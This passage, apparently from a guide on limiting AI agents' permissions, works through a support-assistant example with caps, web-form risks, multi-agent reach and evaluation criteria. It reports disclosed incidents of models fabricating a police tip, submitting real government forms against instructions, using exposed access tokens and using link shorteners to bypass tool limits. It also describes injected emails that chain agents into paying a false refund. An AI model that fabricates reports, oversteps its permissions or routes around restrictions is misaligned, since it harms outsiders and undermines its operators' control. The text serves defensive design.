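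How much harm draft-only sending prevents depends on how well the employee catches harmful drafts. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests. At those rates, employees would send about 5 to 11 of 20 harmful drafts. The email cap doesn't limit drafts, so a runaway assistant could also leave 1,440 drafts in the mailbox. Luis could undo this by spending a morning deleting them.

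### Harm within the permitted scope

If the company applies the first three limits and lets the assistant send its own replies, the assistant can still answer all 15 customers wrongly. If it promised each of them a refund on a $60 order, the refunds would total $900 a day, even though every email would have a permitted recipient, no attachment and no private data.

Tighter mail permissions can't reduce this remaining harm without also stopping useful replies. The company has to reduce it by other means, such as having Luis read any reply that mentions money. This harm is also the easiest to repair, since the people affected are known customers and the company can write to them again.

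### Web forms as a second route

If the company also gives the assistant a browser to look up parcels on the courier's tracking page, the assistant can send messages through the contact forms on that page and most other websites. The email cap doesn't cover these forms, so a runaway assistant that submitted one a minute for four hours would send 240 messages on top of the 20 emails.

Anthropic's models have contacted outsiders through web forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists four kinds of behavior, one of which is "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". The others are exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a tool. Some of the cases involved websites of US federal,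 state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behavior as much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September.

The false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had asked to carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips, but it didn't describe a suspect. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Claude claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and sharing personal information, but didn't mention forms.

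In another evaluation, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the agency's website and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* notes that this happened several times. In a further case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was explicitly instructed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. That instruction depended on the model correctly identifying the last click, whereas code that blocks form submissions at the level of web requests does not.

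People disagree about how serious this was. The Philadelphia police flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to their crime center, but they still objected to "the seriousness of an AI system presenting fabricated information" as a witness's account, and called the two-month delay unacceptable. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that a White House statement referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems. Anthropic is probably right that little harm resulted, but in the case of the tip, that was because of the police department's spam filter, not because of any limit on permissions on Anthropic's side.

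Two of the other cases show that restricting one route can lead an agent to use another. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to use a local government's property map to identify where a photograph was taken, but it could not click through web pages. It found working access tokens in a settings file that the map sends to every browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. Several models also used link shorteners to get past a limit on the length of web addresses in some of Anthropic's fetch tools. The limit was meant to block attacks such as injection, but it applied to the short link instead of the long address behind it.

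For the support assistant, the simplest protection is to replace the browser with a tool that takes a parcel number and returns its status. If the assistant needs a browser, the company can allow only the courier's tracking site and check every redirect, so that a permitted link can't lead to another site. It should also block requests that submit data, except through a form the task requires.

### Reach that no single agent has

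Adding a second agent can increase the damage an attacker can do through the first, even if nobody changes the first agent's permissions. Suppose the support assistant can write notes on tickets but can't pay refunds. The finance department's agent reads ticket notes and pays refunds, but never reads customers' email. Mallory's email persuades the assistant to write "Luis approved a $400 refund" on her ticket, and the finance agent pays her. Each agent stayed within its permissions, and an administrator who reviewed them separately might have approved both.

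Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to find such combinations before anyone deploys the agents. The method treats the company as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, its departments at depth 1 and their systems at depth 2. The distance between two resources depends on D, the depth of the smallest unit that contains both:

Distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

The base distance between two resources is 1/2 if they are in different departments, 1/8 if they are in the same department but different systems, and 1/32 if they are in the same system. F multiplies this distance by a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources.

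The next step is to draw arrows between agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if two conditions hold:

1. The agents can meet, either because the first can write something that the second reads, or because they can send each other messages.
2. The greatest distance between the resources involved is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. If the agents meet through a shared resource, this is the distance between what the first can write and what the second can read. If they exchange messages, all their actions count.

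The support assistant writes ticket notes, and the finance agent reads both those notes and the payment records in another department. With a multiplier of 1.75 for payment records, the greatest distance is 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875. If θ is 0.5, the method draws an arrow from the assistant to the finance agent.

Parisel defines an agent's "effective autonomy" as its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through other agents. The support assistant's effective autonomy therefore includes the finance agent's ability to pay refunds. If the finance agent can influence a third agent, that agent's actions count too. Two agents that exchange messages count as influencing each other even if only one gives orders, because the other's reply may contain an injected instruction.

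An arrow marks a place where the company might add an approval, a run-time check or a narrower permission. Here, the finance agent could require an approval record from Luis's own sign-in and ignore any claims in the note. The arrow doesn't prove that anything harmful has passed between the two agents, or that the second would obey the first.

The method can also miss combinations inside one department. Suppose the support team has an agent that reads customer records and another that sends email, and the two exchange messages. Together they could send Dana's order to Mallory. But the greatest distance between their resources is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 produces no arrow. The distance depends on where resources sit in the organization, not on how dangerous an operation is. A company that sets θ high enough to keep the map readable should still check agents on the same team by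 hand.

Numerical limits add up across agents. Five agents with a cap of 20 emails each can send 100, and an assistant that can create sub-agents may be able to exceed its cap if each new one gets its own counter. The company can prevent this by keeping one counter for the whole task or mailbox. Surapani and colleagues name bounds on aggregation as one of the two main gaps in current authorization systems, along with enforcement while the agent is running.

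### Testing a scoping mechanism

A mechanism that blocks every email would stop every email attack, so the share of attacks stopped says little by itself. A useful evaluation covers at least these five criteria:

| Criterion | What the company can count | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | Planted instructions that fail to reach a forbidden recipient or record | Shi, Kim, Sharma, Peters-Gill and their colleagues |
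| Wrong refusals | Past tickets whose correct reply the rules would have blocked | The same four, mostly as tasks the agent failed to complete |
| User burden | Prompts per ticket, and seconds spent on each | Kim and colleagues (prompts); Hossain and colleagues (seconds) |
| Delay | Extra time before the customer gets an answer | Kim and colleagues |
| Audit records | Emails for which an outsider can work out who authorized what | None of these as a main result |

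Kim and colleagues' test of Prompt Flow Integrity comes closest to being complete, since it covers attacks, completed tasks, warnings and running time. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's security on one set of tasks and its effect on completion on another, so we can't tell from their results how much a given gain in security reduced completion of the same tasks.

The studies provide less evidence about what happens when a system asks the user. The main tests of Prompt Flow Integrity, PAuth and Progent assumed the user's answer, while Hossain and colleagues studied real answers but tested only the approval screen. None of these studies measured a complete system with employees who handle real tickets all day.

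These benchmarks also omit the amount of damage, which matters more for estimating blast radius. They score each attack as a success or a failure, so an agent that forwards one email to an attacker gets the same score as one that forwards the whole mailbox, if either meets the attacker's goal. The results are therefore more useful for estimating p than D. A company can measure D without the model by running a short script that makes the worst calls it can through the assistant's tools and credentials for four hours, using dummy accounts. The company then counts the recipients and records the script reached.

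Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new safeguards blocked every disclosed case in the company's retest. That is a sensible first check, but the developers already knew those cases. A test on new cases would be more informative, as would a count of the legitimate tasks that the safeguards block.

Audit records are harder to score, but Surapani and colleagues give a useful standard. A person should be able to trace each important action to someone who authorized it, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably manage all three. For a reply to Dana, a record that meets the standard might look like this:

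```
authorized_by:  Luis, policy of 7 December
acted:          support-assistant
action:         send_email to dana@example.com
scope:          reply to the sender of ticket 4182
based_on:       Dana's message, order record
decision:       allowed by recipient rule, 14:02
```

The "based_on" line is the most likely to be missing from ordinary mail logs. Somebody could use it to find every reply that used another customer's order. Without it, the record of Mallory's reply would look much like the record of Dana's.

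A record also helps only if somebody reads it. Anthropic had the transcript of the false police tip but didn't discover the tip for 72 days. The police received the tip with the name and contact fields blank, so they couldn't ask the sender about it.

### When permissions are too tight

The cap of 20 emails suits a pilot with 15 tickets a day. If the company later gives the assistant all 200 of its daily tickets and forgets to raise the cap, 180 customers a day will wait for an employee.

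Suppose there is one four-hour runaway a year and 250 working days. A cap of 300 emails a day reduces the number of bad emails from 1,440 to 300 and delays nobody on an ordinary day. Lowering the cap from 300 to 20 prevents at most another 280 bad emails a year but delays 180 × 250 = 45,000 good ones. The lower cap is worthwhile only if a bad email does about 160 times as much harm as a late answer. An unwanted thank-you note does far less harm than that. A leaked customer record may well do more, but restricting which records the assistant can read prevents the leak without delaying replies to other customers.

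Tight permissions can also increase the chance of failure. Anthropic notes that many of its disclosed cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and that the model kept going when it should have stopped. When Yang and colleagues made ordinary tools fail, several models switched to more powerful ones. If the support assistant must resolve every ticket but can't look up a parcel, it may try the browser, the database or anything else it can access.

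When a call is refused, the assistant should still have something it can do, such as passing the ticket to Luis with a note of what it was trying to do. The company then has a list of refused calls, which Luis can review once a week. If the same harmless request appears thirty times, he can add a narrow rule for it.
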